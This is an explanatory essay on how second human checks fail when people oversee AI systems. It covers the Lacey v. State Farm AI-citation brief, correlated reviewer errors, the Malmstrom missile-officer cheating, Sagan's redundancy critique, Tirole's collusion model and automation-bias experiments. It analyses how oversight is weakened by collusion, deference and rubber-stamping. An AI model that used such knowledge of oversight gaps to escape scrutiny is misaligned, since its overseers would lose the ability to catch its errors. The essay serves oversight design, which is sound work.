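# Collusion and merged roles among the people who oversee an AI system

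## What a second human check adds, and how it can fail

Organisations that use AI systems for serious work usually assign people to check them, and when the stakes are high they often add a second approver, a co-monitor or a reviewer from outside the team. The practice is much older than AI: companies ask for two signatures on a cheque, and hospitals have two professionals check some medicines before a patient gets them. A second person takes time and money, and how much they add depends on what they do.

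In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a Californian insurance dispute, having a second law firm on the case did not keep AI errors out of a brief. Ellis George and K&L Gates represented the plaintiff together and filed the ten-page brief in April 2025. A senior lawyer at Ellis George had prepared an outline with AI research tools and emailed it to K&L Gates, whose lawyers worked its citations into the brief. They did not know that AI had produced the citations, and they did not ask. According to the order from the federal court for the Central District of California, C.D. Cal. (2025), apparently nobody at either firm checked the research. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The special master, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle disputes over evidence, noticed two bad citations and wrote to the lawyers. They sent a new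 version the same day, which removed those two but still contained about half a dozen other AI errors. He called the affair "a collective debacle", struck the briefs, refused the plaintiff the disclosure she had asked for, and ordered the firms to pay $31,100, but he penalised no individual lawyer.

The lawyers explained in sworn statements how this happened. The associate who drafted the brief looked up the cases he had found himself, but assumed those in the outline had already been checked, because he had once worked at Ellis George and knew its standards. A partner at K&L Gates presumed that the final proofreading would include a citation check, and did not confirm it. The lawyer who wrote the outline also assumed that somebody had done this check, whereas a lawyer working alone would have known that nobody else would.

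### Oversight, two-person rules and automation bias

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using the system for a particular task. One or more people monitor what the system does and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a person's mere presence doesn't count. Because oversight is deliberate, somebody has to assign the duty to particular people and train them for it. Nobody was assigned this duty for the *Lacey* brief, though plenty of people were involved. The work can also be divided. An operator may watch single outputs while a specialist reviews borderline cases and developers look for trends over months, and each needs to know which part is theirs.

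A two-person rule, also called two-person integrity, dual control or the four-eyes principle, forbids an action unless two authorised people take part. Separation of duties means giving the steps of a task to different people, as when one accountant authorises payments and another reconciles the books. An organisation can have either without the other. Two engineers who write and approve a change together satisfy a two-person rule, but their duties aren't separated. A clerk who places orders and a clerk who pays invoices have separate duties, but may never look at each other's work.

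Automation bias is relying on an automated aid in place of checking other available information. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the two usual forms. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong advice although other information contradicts it. The paper includes an example that did not involve AI, in which the UK Post Office trusted a faulty accounting system and 736 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted, because the people in charge found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were thieves than that the software was faulty.

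In *Lacey*, only the lawyer who used the AI tools showed automation bias, missing an invented case because he trusted the software. His colleagues missed it because they trusted him and did not know he had used AI. A warning about AI errors addressed to everyone who knowingly used AI would therefore have reached only him.

### Honest mistakes and dishonest colleagues

People add a second person either to catch honest mistakes or to stop a dishonest colleague from acting alone. A rule can serve one purpose well and the other badly. If a machine starts only when two people turn separate keys, a lone saboteur cannot start it, but two people who have misread the same instruction can. A proofreader catches mistakes but cannot stop an author from changing the text afterward.

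The timing of a second check also affects how well it catches mistakes and how well it prevents tampering. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018), a paper on human checking in high-hazard industries, collects the definitions used there. In peer-checking, two people work at the same time and place, and the second watches before and during the action to prevent an error. In independent verification, a second person confirms the result at a different time and place. Working side by side makes it harder for either person to tamper with anything unseen, but it also lets the second person learn what the first expects to find, and people who expect to see a closed valve are prone to see one. A separate, later check is less influenced by the first person's expectations, but it leaves that person alone with the equipment in the meantime, and it finds problems too late if the action cannot be undone.

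Sabotage also differs from honest mistakes because a dishonest colleague can choose the moment, and will wait until the reviewer is someone tired or a friend. A reviewer's record on honest mistakes is therefore a poor guide to how often the same reviewer would catch sabotage, which limits what any calculation can show.

### Four ways to lose the second check

Role collapse happens when two oversight duties meant for different people end up with one person, or with nobody, as the citation check did in *Lacey*.

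Understaffing is a simpler problem of too few people for the amount of work. It may not show in the records, because an approver who lacks the time to examine every item can still sign them all without examining them, which is called rubber-stamping.

A reviewer defers when they accept another reviewer's verdict instead of checking for themselves. This is often sensible, since nobody can check everything and the colleague is usually right. The harm is that the record shows two approvals when only one person checked.

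Collusion means that overseers agree, openly or tacitly, to hide something from those they report to. They may already see the fault, so training them to spot it better would not help. In the C.D. Cal. order in *Lacey*, the special master did not find collusion and accepted the lawyers' sworn accounts, but still judged their conduct as a whole reckless and "tantamount to bad faith".

When Watson and Sides helped to review the checking arrangements of a British nuclear operator, they found that two-person checks had become a superficial routine. Staff believed that someone else would spot any errors, and people checking the work of someone senior might not raise a concern. Both work for a consultancy, and their paper promotes its own framework and gives no rates, so it is evidence that these failures occur and little more. More troublingly, they write that industries trust two-person checks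 despite a lack of evidence that the checks work. In a 2012 review of double-checking in medicine, Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara found too little evidence to support or reject the practice. The most informative cases come from nuclear crews, flight simulators, fingerprint examiners, breast screening, a self-driving test car, an EU law, AI developers and AI-written code, and some of them predate modern AI.

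### The arithmetic of two reviewers

If two reviewers each miss a real fault with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, so that a miss by one doesn't change the other's chance of a miss, then both miss it with probability *p*². For *p* = 0.1 that is 1%. Out of 1,000 faults, on average, the first reviewer misses 100 and the second catches 90 of those, leaving 10. People who ask for a second signature tend to have this tenfold reduction in mind.

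Real reviewers often make correlated errors, which are errors that fall on the same items. To put this into the formula, write 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Each reviewer's score then has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*). If the correlation between the two scores is *r*, their covariance is *r* times *p*(1 − *p*), and the chance that both scores equal 1 is the product of the means plus the covariance:

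P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. With *r* = 1, it gives 10%, the same as with only one reviewer.

The second reviewer still catches 90% of all faults, but now catches only 45 of the 100 that the first reviewer let through, which produces the 5.5%. Managers can easily overlook this, because testing the two reviewers separately shows two excellent records and no sign of trouble.

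The other way to lose the benefit is not to look. Suppose that the errors are independent again, but the second reviewer examines only a fraction *e* of the items, picked without regard to difficulty, and waves the rest through. A fault that has passed the first reviewer now survives in either of two ways: the second reviewer skips it, with probability 1 − *e*, or examines it and misses it, with probability *e* × *p*. Multiplying by the first reviewer's miss rate gives:

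P(both miss) = *p*(1 − *e* + *ep*) = *p*(1 − *e*(1 − *p*))

If the second reviewer examines one item in five, so that *e* = 0.2, the joint miss rate is 0.1 × (1 − 0.18), or 8.2%. Both problems can occur together, in which case the formula becomes *p*(1 − *e*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)). For reviewers who each miss one fault in ten when they look:

| Second reviewer | Independent errors (*r* = 0) | Correlated errors (*r* = 0.5) |
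|---|---|---|
| examines every item | 1% | 5.5% |
| examines one item in five | 8.2% | 9.1% |
| examines nothing | 10% | 10% |

A pair can do worse than one person. All these figures assume that the first reviewer works as hard as before. If the second reviewer examines one item in five, and the first relaxes because there is a second, a rise in the first reviewer's miss rate from 10% to a little over 12% is enough to cancel the gain. Watson and Sides mention that one person outperforms two on some tasks, and attribute this to dependence between the checkers.

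Extra reviewers also raise more false alarms. If two independent reviewers each object to 5% of sound items, and either can block an item, together they will hold up nearly 10% of sound items. These delays create pressure to approve items without checking them carefully, which lowers *e*.

### Why more reviewers soon stop helping

If two reviewers let 5.5% of faults through, whether adding a third would help depends on why the reviewers' errors are correlated.

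Some faults may be hard for everyone to see. Suppose that no reviewer on the team can see one fault in 19, and that each reviewer independently misses one in 20 of the rest. Each person then misses 10% of faults overall, and the correlation between any two reviewers' misses is 0.5. A third reviewer cuts the share of faults that everyone misses from 5.5% to about 5.3%, and more reviewers would barely lower it further. If each person still missed 10% of faults but all their errors were independent, the third reviewer would cut that share from 1% to 0.1%.

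Some safety systems run two separately written programs side by side so that one can act if the other fails. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 system* (pfd is the probability of failure on demand) explains Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 idea that some inputs are intrinsically harder than others. If one program fails on a randomly chosen input, that input was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely than usual to fail on it too, even if the programs have no contact with each other. The same reasoning applies to people whenever some items are harder for everyone.

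The mathematics of voting supports the same conclusion. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, studied majority votes between two options. If every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its probability of being right approaches certainty as it grows. Under these conditions, if each voter is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time with three voters and 99.1% of the time with five.

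That result depends mostly on the voters' errors being independent, and they rarely are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that voters who never influence one another can still make correlated errors, because they share evidence and methods, and sometimes a hot or noisy room. A secret ballot doesn't remove these shared influences. If a witness misleads all the voters, another ten who hear the same witness add very little. On more realistic assumptions, a majority still becomes more reliable as the group grows, but its reliability levels off below certainty. The limit is the probability that the shared circumstances point towards the truth, plus half the probability that they point neither way.

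Ladha showed in 1992 that large majorities still approach certainty when voters are somewhat dependent, provided the average correlation between them is small enough. The limit is easiest to see in a model where people copy a leader, which Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* takes from work by Boland and colleagues. Each voter would be right with probability *c* when judging alone, but with probability *f* copies the leader's vote instead. When the leader is wrong, only the voters who did not copy can be right, and their share of a large group is (1 − *f*)*c*. A correct majority needs that share to exceed one half, so *f* has to stay below 1 − 1/(2*c*). For voters who are right 90% of the time, the limit is about 44%. If they copy more often than that, a large group is right exactly when the leader is, so it is 90% reliable, the same as one person.

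These theorems concern majority votes, but under most two-person rules a single objection can stop the action, which makes occasional copying less damaging. Suppose that a second and a third reviewer each copy the first on half the items, and choose those items independently of each other. The first two reviewers together still miss 5.5% of faults, as with shared blind spots, but adding the third reduces this to about 3%. A veto doesn't help when nobody can see the fault, or when everyone defers to a senior colleague on the same items.

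Nuclear risk analysts build a similar caution into their estimates, though by convention and not from measured rates. Under SPAR-H, a method for estimating how often plant staff make errors, a third error in a series of checks counts as at least moderately dependent on the earlier ones, and a fourth as at least highly dependent, unless the analyst documents a good reason for less. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, confine the rule to people who check over the operator's shoulder, where familiarity and trust matter. They add that a different crew or a long delay does not guarantee independence, because a whole organisation can share a mistaken belief. In their account, new information breaks the dependence if it is strong enough to change a person's picture of the situation.

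Reviewers who work in sequence can also end up copying one another without anyone being lazy. Suppose equally good reviewers see the earlier verdicts before giving their own, and the first two pass an item. The third thinks it faulty, reasons that two opinions outweigh one, and passes it. The fourth sees three approvals, only two of which rest on the reviewer's own judgment, and does the same. In this pattern, called an information cascade, each person sensibly follows the earlier verdicts, so the later verdicts add no new information.

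Blind review, in which a reviewer does not know what earlier reviewers concluded, prevents the cascade and most other copying. It does not remove blind spots that reviewers share, so a team also needs reviewers who use different evidence or different methods. An organisation can measure the problem with seeded errors, which are known faults placed in the review stream to test how often reviewers catch them. If both reviewers check the same seeded errors separately, the results show how often each one misses an error and how correlated their misses are. The organisation can then estimate how much deference adds to that correlation by comparing these results with those from reviews in which the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict.

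## Nuclear weapons crews: the two-person rule and shared cheating

Some of the strictest two-person rules protect nuclear weapons. In the United States, two Air Force officers at a time staff each launch control center for Minuteman land-based intercontinental missiles. Under Air Force Instruction 91-104, the aim of this "two-person concept" is that no individual should be able to launch a weapon alone, whether by accident or out of malice. Instruction 91-101 adds that both people must know the task and be able to notice when the other does something wrong or unauthorised.

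### How two officers launch a missile

A launch order arrives with an authorisation code. The crew's two officers keep a matching code in a sealed envelope, inside a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one of the locks. They take out the envelope and compare the codes. If both agree that the order is genuine, each puts a launch key into a slot, and they turn the keys at the same moment. The slots are too far apart for one person to reach both. The crew of another launch control center must also check the code and turn its own two keys before any missile can launch.

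The two locks prevent a lone officer from reading the code in advance and faking an order to match it. Both officers compare the codes, which exposes a false or garbled order and prevents one person's misreading from starting a launch. The distance between the slots stops an officer who has stolen a colleague's key or taken it by force. Two officers in one center who agree to launch without an order still need two accomplices in another center.

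Most of this works no matter how tired or trusting the officers are. At Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, crew members fell asleep when they should have been watching a container of missile codes. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the codes stayed secure because the containers were locked and only the crew knew the combinations.

The two-person rule gives strong protection against a rogue officer but none against a bad order, because the codes only establish that the order came from the proper source. Neither officer checks whether launching is a good idea, and the president needs nobody's approval to give the order. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering after he asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles came from a sane president.

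### Cheating at Malmstrom

Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana houses one of the three wings that operate the missiles. It had roughly 190 launch officers in early 2014, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom*. That January, the Air Force announced that many of them had shared answers to the monthly tests on their procedures.

By late March investigators had implicated 100 officers, about half of the launch officers on the base, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). The main investigation reviewed 88 cases, found evidence of wrongdoing in 79 and cleared nine officers. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* reports that 71 of the 79 had sent or received test material, three had asked for it without getting it, and five had known about the cheating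 and kept quiet.

Four officers were at the center of the ring. They shared answers by text message and photograph, and one message included a picture of a classified answer. The evidence on their phones went back to November 2011, two years before the latest messages.

Each officer took three tests a month, each with about 30 questions. The pass mark was 90%, which allowed three mistakes, but officers felt they had to score 100% because commanders sometimes based promotions on the scores alone. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who led the command responsible for the missiles, said that none of the officers had needed the answers to pass. The results of a January retest give his claim some support. Air Force Global Strike Command reported that 97% passed, in line with past averages, and that three people failed. Those figures imply a group of about 100, which is only part of the missile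 force. Former officers also told WRVO (2014), a public radio station, that crews performed well in monthly simulator sessions, where instructors watched them and nobody could cheat.

Investigators concluded that no commander took part in the cheating or knew the specific methods, but that leaders had tacitly condoned helping people who might fall short of a perfect score. In their survey of missile officers, 60.2% agreed at least to some degree that squadron leaders knew of improper behaviour. Instructors at the training base in California had led students to expect help on tests at their first posting, according to the Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership*.

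Wilson told reporters that the affair would probably never have happened without the four officers at the center. That is hard to reconcile with what the trainees had learned before they arrived. He also said that the Air Force had found no cheating at the other two missile bases, but it had relied mainly on questioning groups of officers and asking every crew member about compromised tests. Investigators searched phones only at Malmstrom. Former officers told NPR that people had cheated at F.E. Warren, the missile base in Wyoming (*To stop cheating nuclear officers ditch the grades*, 2014).

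Air Force detectives discovered the cheating by chance. They were investigating illegal drug use when they found test answers on the phones of officers at Malmstrom. The investigators acknowledged in their report that the cheating might otherwise have stayed hidden, according to Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*.

The Air Force removed nine of the base's leaders, and the wing commander resigned. The Air Force also made the tests pass-fail, so a perfect score no longer helped anyone. It planned to evaluate crews on a 17-month cycle, as it does for aircrews, with written tests, a simulator session and observation on the job. By July, NPR reported, simulator performance was to count for more in promotions.

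Investigators also found that training and evaluation had merged. Simulator sessions meant for practice had become examinations, which discouraged crews from revealing weaknesses to the people who were supposed to help fix them. This was a form of role collapse, since the trainers had also become judges. In a separate study of training and evaluation, a small team of Air Force officers reached largely the same conclusions, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015).

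### What the cheating implies for the rule

The cheating scandal gives little reason to doubt that the two-person rule prevents unauthorised launches. The officers colluded on tests, but nobody found a crew that had colluded on a launch. Helping a friend get a perfect score is very different from starting a nuclear war, and two officers who swap exam answers still cannot launch anything without another crew.

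The cheating does give reason to doubt the parts of the two-person rule that rely on the officers themselves. Instruction 91-101 requires each officer to know the job well enough to catch the other's mistakes, and for two years some of the Air Force's evidence that they did was false. The officers may well have been competent, but the Air Force could no longer tell from their scores.

It is more worrying that none of the 79 officers reported the cheating. If each had independently had a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that all of them would keep quiet would have been less than 2%. Either nearly all of them were even less willing to report it than that, or they had the same reasons not to. The second explanation fits the evidence better, because they had the same friends, commanders and promotion system. Unwillingness to report can be correlated, just as errors can, and adding people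 who face the same pressures then does little to expose a secret. The problem is worst for minor breaches, where reporting a colleague seems disloyal and staying silent seems harmless.

Organisations also tend to underestimate conspiracies. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) cites a database of crimes, about 10% of which involved several insiders working together. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material, nobody rated an insider conspiracy as highly credible.

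A two-person rule can also fail when neither person is dishonest. In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. The thieves kidnapped the families of two managers and forced both to help. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but he was acquitted. The rule made the robbery harder only because the thieves needed two sets of hostages.

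### Sagan's warning about adding people

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many officials and experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. Engineers install backup parts so that a system still works if one fails, but they calculate the benefit by assuming that the parts do not affect each other. Sagan described three ways this assumption can fail: common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

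A common-mode error is a fault that makes every component fail at once. Sagan's example, which Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes at length, is a jet engine that catches fire and destroys the others. Let each of *n* engines fail independently with probability *q*, and let a share *c* of failures bring down the whole aircraft. The aircraft is lost if at least one engine fails in that way, or if all of them fail in the ordinary way:

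P(loss) = 1 − (1 − *cq*)ⁿ + ((1 − *c*)*q*)ⁿ

Sagan assumed that *c*, the chance that one engine's failure also disables the others, is 0.4. Suppose each engine has a 0.1 probability of failing, which is far too high for a real engine but keeps the numbers readable. The chance of losing the aircraft is then 10% with one engine and 8.2% with two, but 11.5% with three, above the risk with one. Boeing used a similar analysis when it chose two engines for its 777.

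Among guards, the equivalent is a traitor. In 1984, after death threats against the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi, officials added security staff at her home, mainly to stop an attack from outside. Two of her bodyguards, one of them newly added, murdered her.

Machines and people can also produce such an error together. Sagan's earlier book describes how American commanders kept a B-52 bomber circling over the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that if they lost contact with the radar, the bomber's crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. The bomber crashed about seven miles from the base. Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009) explains that if it had hit the radar, commanders might have thought a nuclear attack had begun.

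Social shirking means doing less because others will take up the slack. Spare people are prone to it because, unlike spare engines, they know about each other. Bunn and Sagan find it in the army's handling of Major Nidal Hasan, a psychiatrist who shot dead 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. At his previous post, he had spent years defending suicide bombers in front of colleagues and superiors. Officers there knew he would soon move to Fort Hood and that, if they raised no objection, he would become somebody else's problem. Meanwhile, two offices of a counterterrorism task force each believed the other was following his emails to a suspected terrorist, but neither was.

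In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) gives the example of the Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed it, but it crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to catch the fault. The crash alone can't show whether this is true, because 100 people who all worked hard would also have missed a fault that was hard for everyone to see. Flight-simulator experiments have tested more directly whether people put in less effort when they share a task.

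Overcompensation occurs when people take more risks because they trust the backup. Sagan's main example is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets worried that cold weather would keep a seal from closing in time. Four senior managers at first supported a delay, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of a second seal behind the first, though the cold had affected both. This interpretation is contested. The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributes the decision to rules and habits at NASA that had made growing risks seem acceptable.

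### How much depends on the shirking rate

Sagan illustrated shirking with an assumed rate, and Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how strongly the result depends on it. In Sagan's illustration, a guard working alone succeeds 75% of the time, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn tried reducing it by 15% or 5% of its current value instead. If one guard's success is enough, and the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently, these assumptions give the following chances that the force succeeds:

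| Number of guards | 15 points off per added guard | 15% off per added guard | 5% off per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Six guards are useless under the first assumption and almost certain to succeed under the last. Bunn thought the milder assumptions more plausible because many sites around the world employ large guard forces, but he had no data on how often guards actually shirk and knew of no public data. He suggested collecting some from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage. But the guards know when these exercises are coming, so they are likely to shirk less than usual.

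Bunn also pointed out that a larger force makes some protections possible. A site with very few guards may not have enough people for a two-person rule, and one traitor among five guards is much more dangerous than one among twenty. He accepted that hurried hiring could do harm through longer shifts, weaker background checks and less training.

*Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) replied that an earlier article in the same journal had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. In another reply, *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (2004), Carroll was most concerned that redundancy makes people feel safe, according to a summary by Navid Ghaffarzadegan. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulated Sagan's argument on a computer. In the simulation, common-mode error made security worse as managers hired more guards, and shirking wasted effort and added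 to the damage. Overcompensation did not cause a decline by itself, but it left the system more exposed to common-mode error. The simulation assumes that traitors can join more easily when hiring outpaces supervision, so it shows how Sagan's mechanisms could interact but doesn't measure how often they occur.

Common-mode error is also a weaker objection to a two-key rule than to a larger guard force. Each new guard gets access and often a gun, and could do harm alone. A second keyholder can block a launch but cannot start one alone. Shirking and overcompensation are problems for both.

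### Tirole's price for an honest report

Overseers can also make a deal with the person they oversee. The French economist Jean Tirole modelled this in a 1985 working paper, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, which he published in a journal the following year.

The model has an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The worker's output depends on effort and on productivity, which can be high regardless of effort. The owner sees only the output, so a highly productive worker can work less and claim that the job was hard. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the worker's productivity, and can hide it but cannot forge it. The worker gains if the proof stays hidden, so the worker is willing to pay for the supervisor's silence.

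The owner can prevent the deal by making an honest report worth at least as much to the supervisor as the bribe. In Tirole's 1986 version, the supervisor dislikes risk. A reward that depends on what the supervisor finds makes their income uncertain, so the owner has to pay extra to compensate. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) explains that a 1992 version instead assumes that some of each bribe's value is lost in the transfer. This is realistic, because people who must hide a payment often use favours, which may be worth less to the recipient than they cost the giver.

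Suppose that hiding the evidence is worth 100 to the worker, and that 60% of a bribe's value reaches the supervisor. The worker will pay at most 100, which gives the supervisor 60. The owner must therefore offer at least 60 for reporting the evidence, and slightly more to make the supervisor clearly prefer honesty. If hiding is worth *B* and a share *k* of the bribe gets through, the condition is:

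reward for reporting ≥ *k* × *B*

If evidence turns up in one inspection out of ten, the reward costs the owner an average of 6 per inspection. The owner should pay it only if the hidden problem would cost more.

A worker can also pay the supervisor to rubber-stamp the work without inspecting it. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model. In the example, a skipped inspection saves the worker an average of 10, so the supervisor can get 6 for skipping it. If inspecting also takes effort that the supervisor values at 1, an honest inspection must earn the supervisor at least 7 on average, which raises the necessary reward from 60 to 70. The extra 10 is the value of that effort divided by the chance of finding something. It becomes negligible when inspections take little effort and usually find something, which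 fits the paper's finding that the owner can then ignore this kind of collusion.

Officers at Malmstrom had little to gain from reporting the cheating. An officer who exposed it would have hurt friends and lost their help, and a squadron commander who did so would have spoiled the scores that superiors wanted to see. The officers traded favours, but their incentives were much the same as if they had traded money.

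Rotation works by reducing *k*, the share of a bribe that gets through. People who expect to work together for years can repay favours later and know whom to trust. If rotation reduces *k* from 60% to 30%, the necessary reward falls from 60 to 30. Some experience is lost, since each new supervisor has to learn the work. Rotation also needs newcomers who don't share the habit of cheating, and officers came to Malmstrom already expecting help on tests.

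Separate reporting lines remove a penalty for honesty. Suppose the supervisor's manager also benefits from hiding the evidence, and can punish the supervisor for reporting it with a bad assignment that the supervisor would pay 20 to avoid. The reward for reporting then has to be 80 instead of 60. If the supervisor answers to someone with no stake in the matter, 60 is enough.

A second supervisor can make it more expensive for the worker to buy silence. Suppose two supervisors see the same evidence, like the two people who must approve sensitive changes at some AI companies, and the owner offers a single prize to whoever reports it first. To keep both quiet, the worker must give each of them as much as the prize. With a prize of 30, that costs the worker 50 per supervisor, or 100 in total, which is exactly what hiding the evidence is worth to the worker. Any prize above 30 makes the bribes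 cost more than that, so the owner pays half as much as with one supervisor, before counting the second salary. In a student paper that extends Tirole's model, Xiong finds that a second supervisor working in parallel is always cost-efficient for the owner if the contracts prevent collusion.

If the supervisors can collude, this saving disappears. They can agree not to report and split what the worker pays them. Together they give up only one prize of 30, which the worker can match by paying 50, well below the 100 that silence is worth. The owner has to raise the prize back to 60 and now also pays a second salary for no benefit.

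The second supervisor therefore has to be someone the first cannot easily make a deal with. The Minuteman rule is meant to ensure this by requiring a crew in a different launch control center, but crews who share a base and have each other's phone numbers can still make deals. After the cheating at Malmstrom, the Air Force removed the commanders of the base's three missile squadrons.

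## Flight simulator experiments: one person or two watching an automated aid

Bunn had no data on how much guards slack off when they share a job. Psychologists have measured something similar by asking people to watch an automated aid, either alone or with a partner. Most of this work predates modern AI, and the aids were simple programs that read gauges or ran a simulated chemical plant, but it is still some of the most direct evidence on whether a second person catches what the first one misses.

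*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes one of the first such experiments, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in a journal in 2000. They recruited 144 students; 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, which made 48 crews of each size.

### Flying with an unreliable aid

Each crew completed four simulated flights on a NASA program that imitates the monitoring work of airline pilots. The most demanding job was to use a joystick to keep the aircraft's symbol lined up with a moving circle. Meanwhile, a map showed the aircraft passing red and blue triangles, and at each one the student had to press the button of the same colour, as if radioing in a position. The student also had to watch a set of gauges and press a gauge's button if it entered its red zone, or a reset button if three did so together. An automated aid announced all these events and recommended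 what to press.

The experimenters deliberately made the aid imperfect. Six times it failed to announce an event, which gave the crew a chance to make an omission error. Another six times it gave a wrong instruction, for example by reporting that a normal gauge was in the red zone, and a crew that obeyed made a commission error. Everyone knew that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always right, so crews could avoid either error by checking the correct part of the screen.

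An earlier experiment in the same report shows how much the aid itself contributed to the omissions. In it, 80 students worked alone, half of them with an aid. Students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six critical events, while those with an aid that did not announce these events missed 2.44. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, against 84 for the others. But the aid concentrated their omissions on the events it did not announce, so two people who rely on the same aid will tend to miss the same things.

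In the two-person crews, the experimenters randomly chose one student as the pilot, who handled the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the map and gauges. The co-pilot was also supposed to solve as many as possible of 75 multiplication problems with two-digit numbers, to imitate a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work.

The crews received one of three kinds of training. In the first, students were told they could check the aid's instructions against the map and gauges, and in the second, they were told they had to. In the third, they were also required to check, and they learned that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every instruction from the aid.

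### What the second person added

On average, crews made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of a possible six of each. Neither a second person nor the "Verify" prompt made a significant difference to either number.

Only the training about automation bias helped, and it reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Crews who received it made 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.84 after the normal training and 3.31 when the experimenters told them they must verify. A likely reason for the difference is that a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to check, whereas nothing on the aid's display shows when it has missed an event. Even the best-trained crews obeyed 43% of the wrong instructions.

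Skitka then tested whether people follow a faulty aid because they distrust the gauges or because they never look at them. In one study, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft with two engines, one of them damaged. The computer indicated that one engine was damaged, while the gauges indicated the other. Skitka told the students how reliable each source was, varied those figures, and asked each time which engine they would shut down. They generally followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had mostly failed to check the gauges. In two similar studies, people also often leaned towards acting when only one source recommended it, and the aid in the simulator consistently recommended action.

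If that is right, a co-pilot could have prevented many commission errors just by reading the gauge aloud. Most of the time, the co-pilot either did not look at it or did not speak up in time.

### How far the crews fell short of independence

Crews made an average of 1.85 omission errors out of six, a miss rate of 31%. If two checkers each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss about 9.5% of them (0.31 × 0.31), or 0.6 events out of six. The rate for commission errors is 54%, so two independent checkers would jointly make about 1.8 errors instead of 3.25. These figures use the average over all crews as the rate for one person, because Skitka does not report separate averages for people working alone and in pairs.

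Given the spread of scores that Skitka reports, an experiment with 48 crews of each kind would detect a drop from 1.85 omission errors to 0.6 about nine times out of ten, but a drop of half an error only about one time in four. The result is therefore strong evidence that adding a second person did not bring the full benefit of independence, though it may still have helped a little.

The design also made it hard for the second person to help. Co-pilots had to do arithmetic and had no buttons to press. Gauges returned to normal after ten seconds in the red zone, so a co-pilot who noticed one had to tell the pilot quickly. The participants were students earning course credit, and no passengers were at risk. A trained colleague with no other tasks and the power to block an action might do much better.

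Skitka's collaborators at NASA ran a parallel study with professional pilots in a more realistic simulator. The pilots also showed automation bias, so it isn't limited to inexperienced students. But they all flew in two-person crews, so the study cannot show how much having a second pilot helped.

### Social loafing

Psychologists had reasons to expect that a second person could either help or hurt. The presence of other people often improves performance on simple or familiar tasks. But, as Sagan warned, people who share a task also tend to shirk, which psychologists call social loafing. In a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski, which Skitka cites, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone.

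Skitka's experiment counted errors but did not record who looked at what, so its results do not separate loafing from distraction by the arithmetic. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, a 2016 study by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey from the Technical University of Berlin, recorded participants' checks directly. Its 36 participants ran a simulated control room for a chemical plant. One of their jobs was to supervise an automated process that made 144 decisions in about 48 minutes. To check a decision fully, a participant had to click on two readings. Some participants believed they alone were responsible for this job, while others had a partner doing the same job at the next workstation. Partners could not see each other's screens or talk, and the experimenters told them that only the team's result would count.

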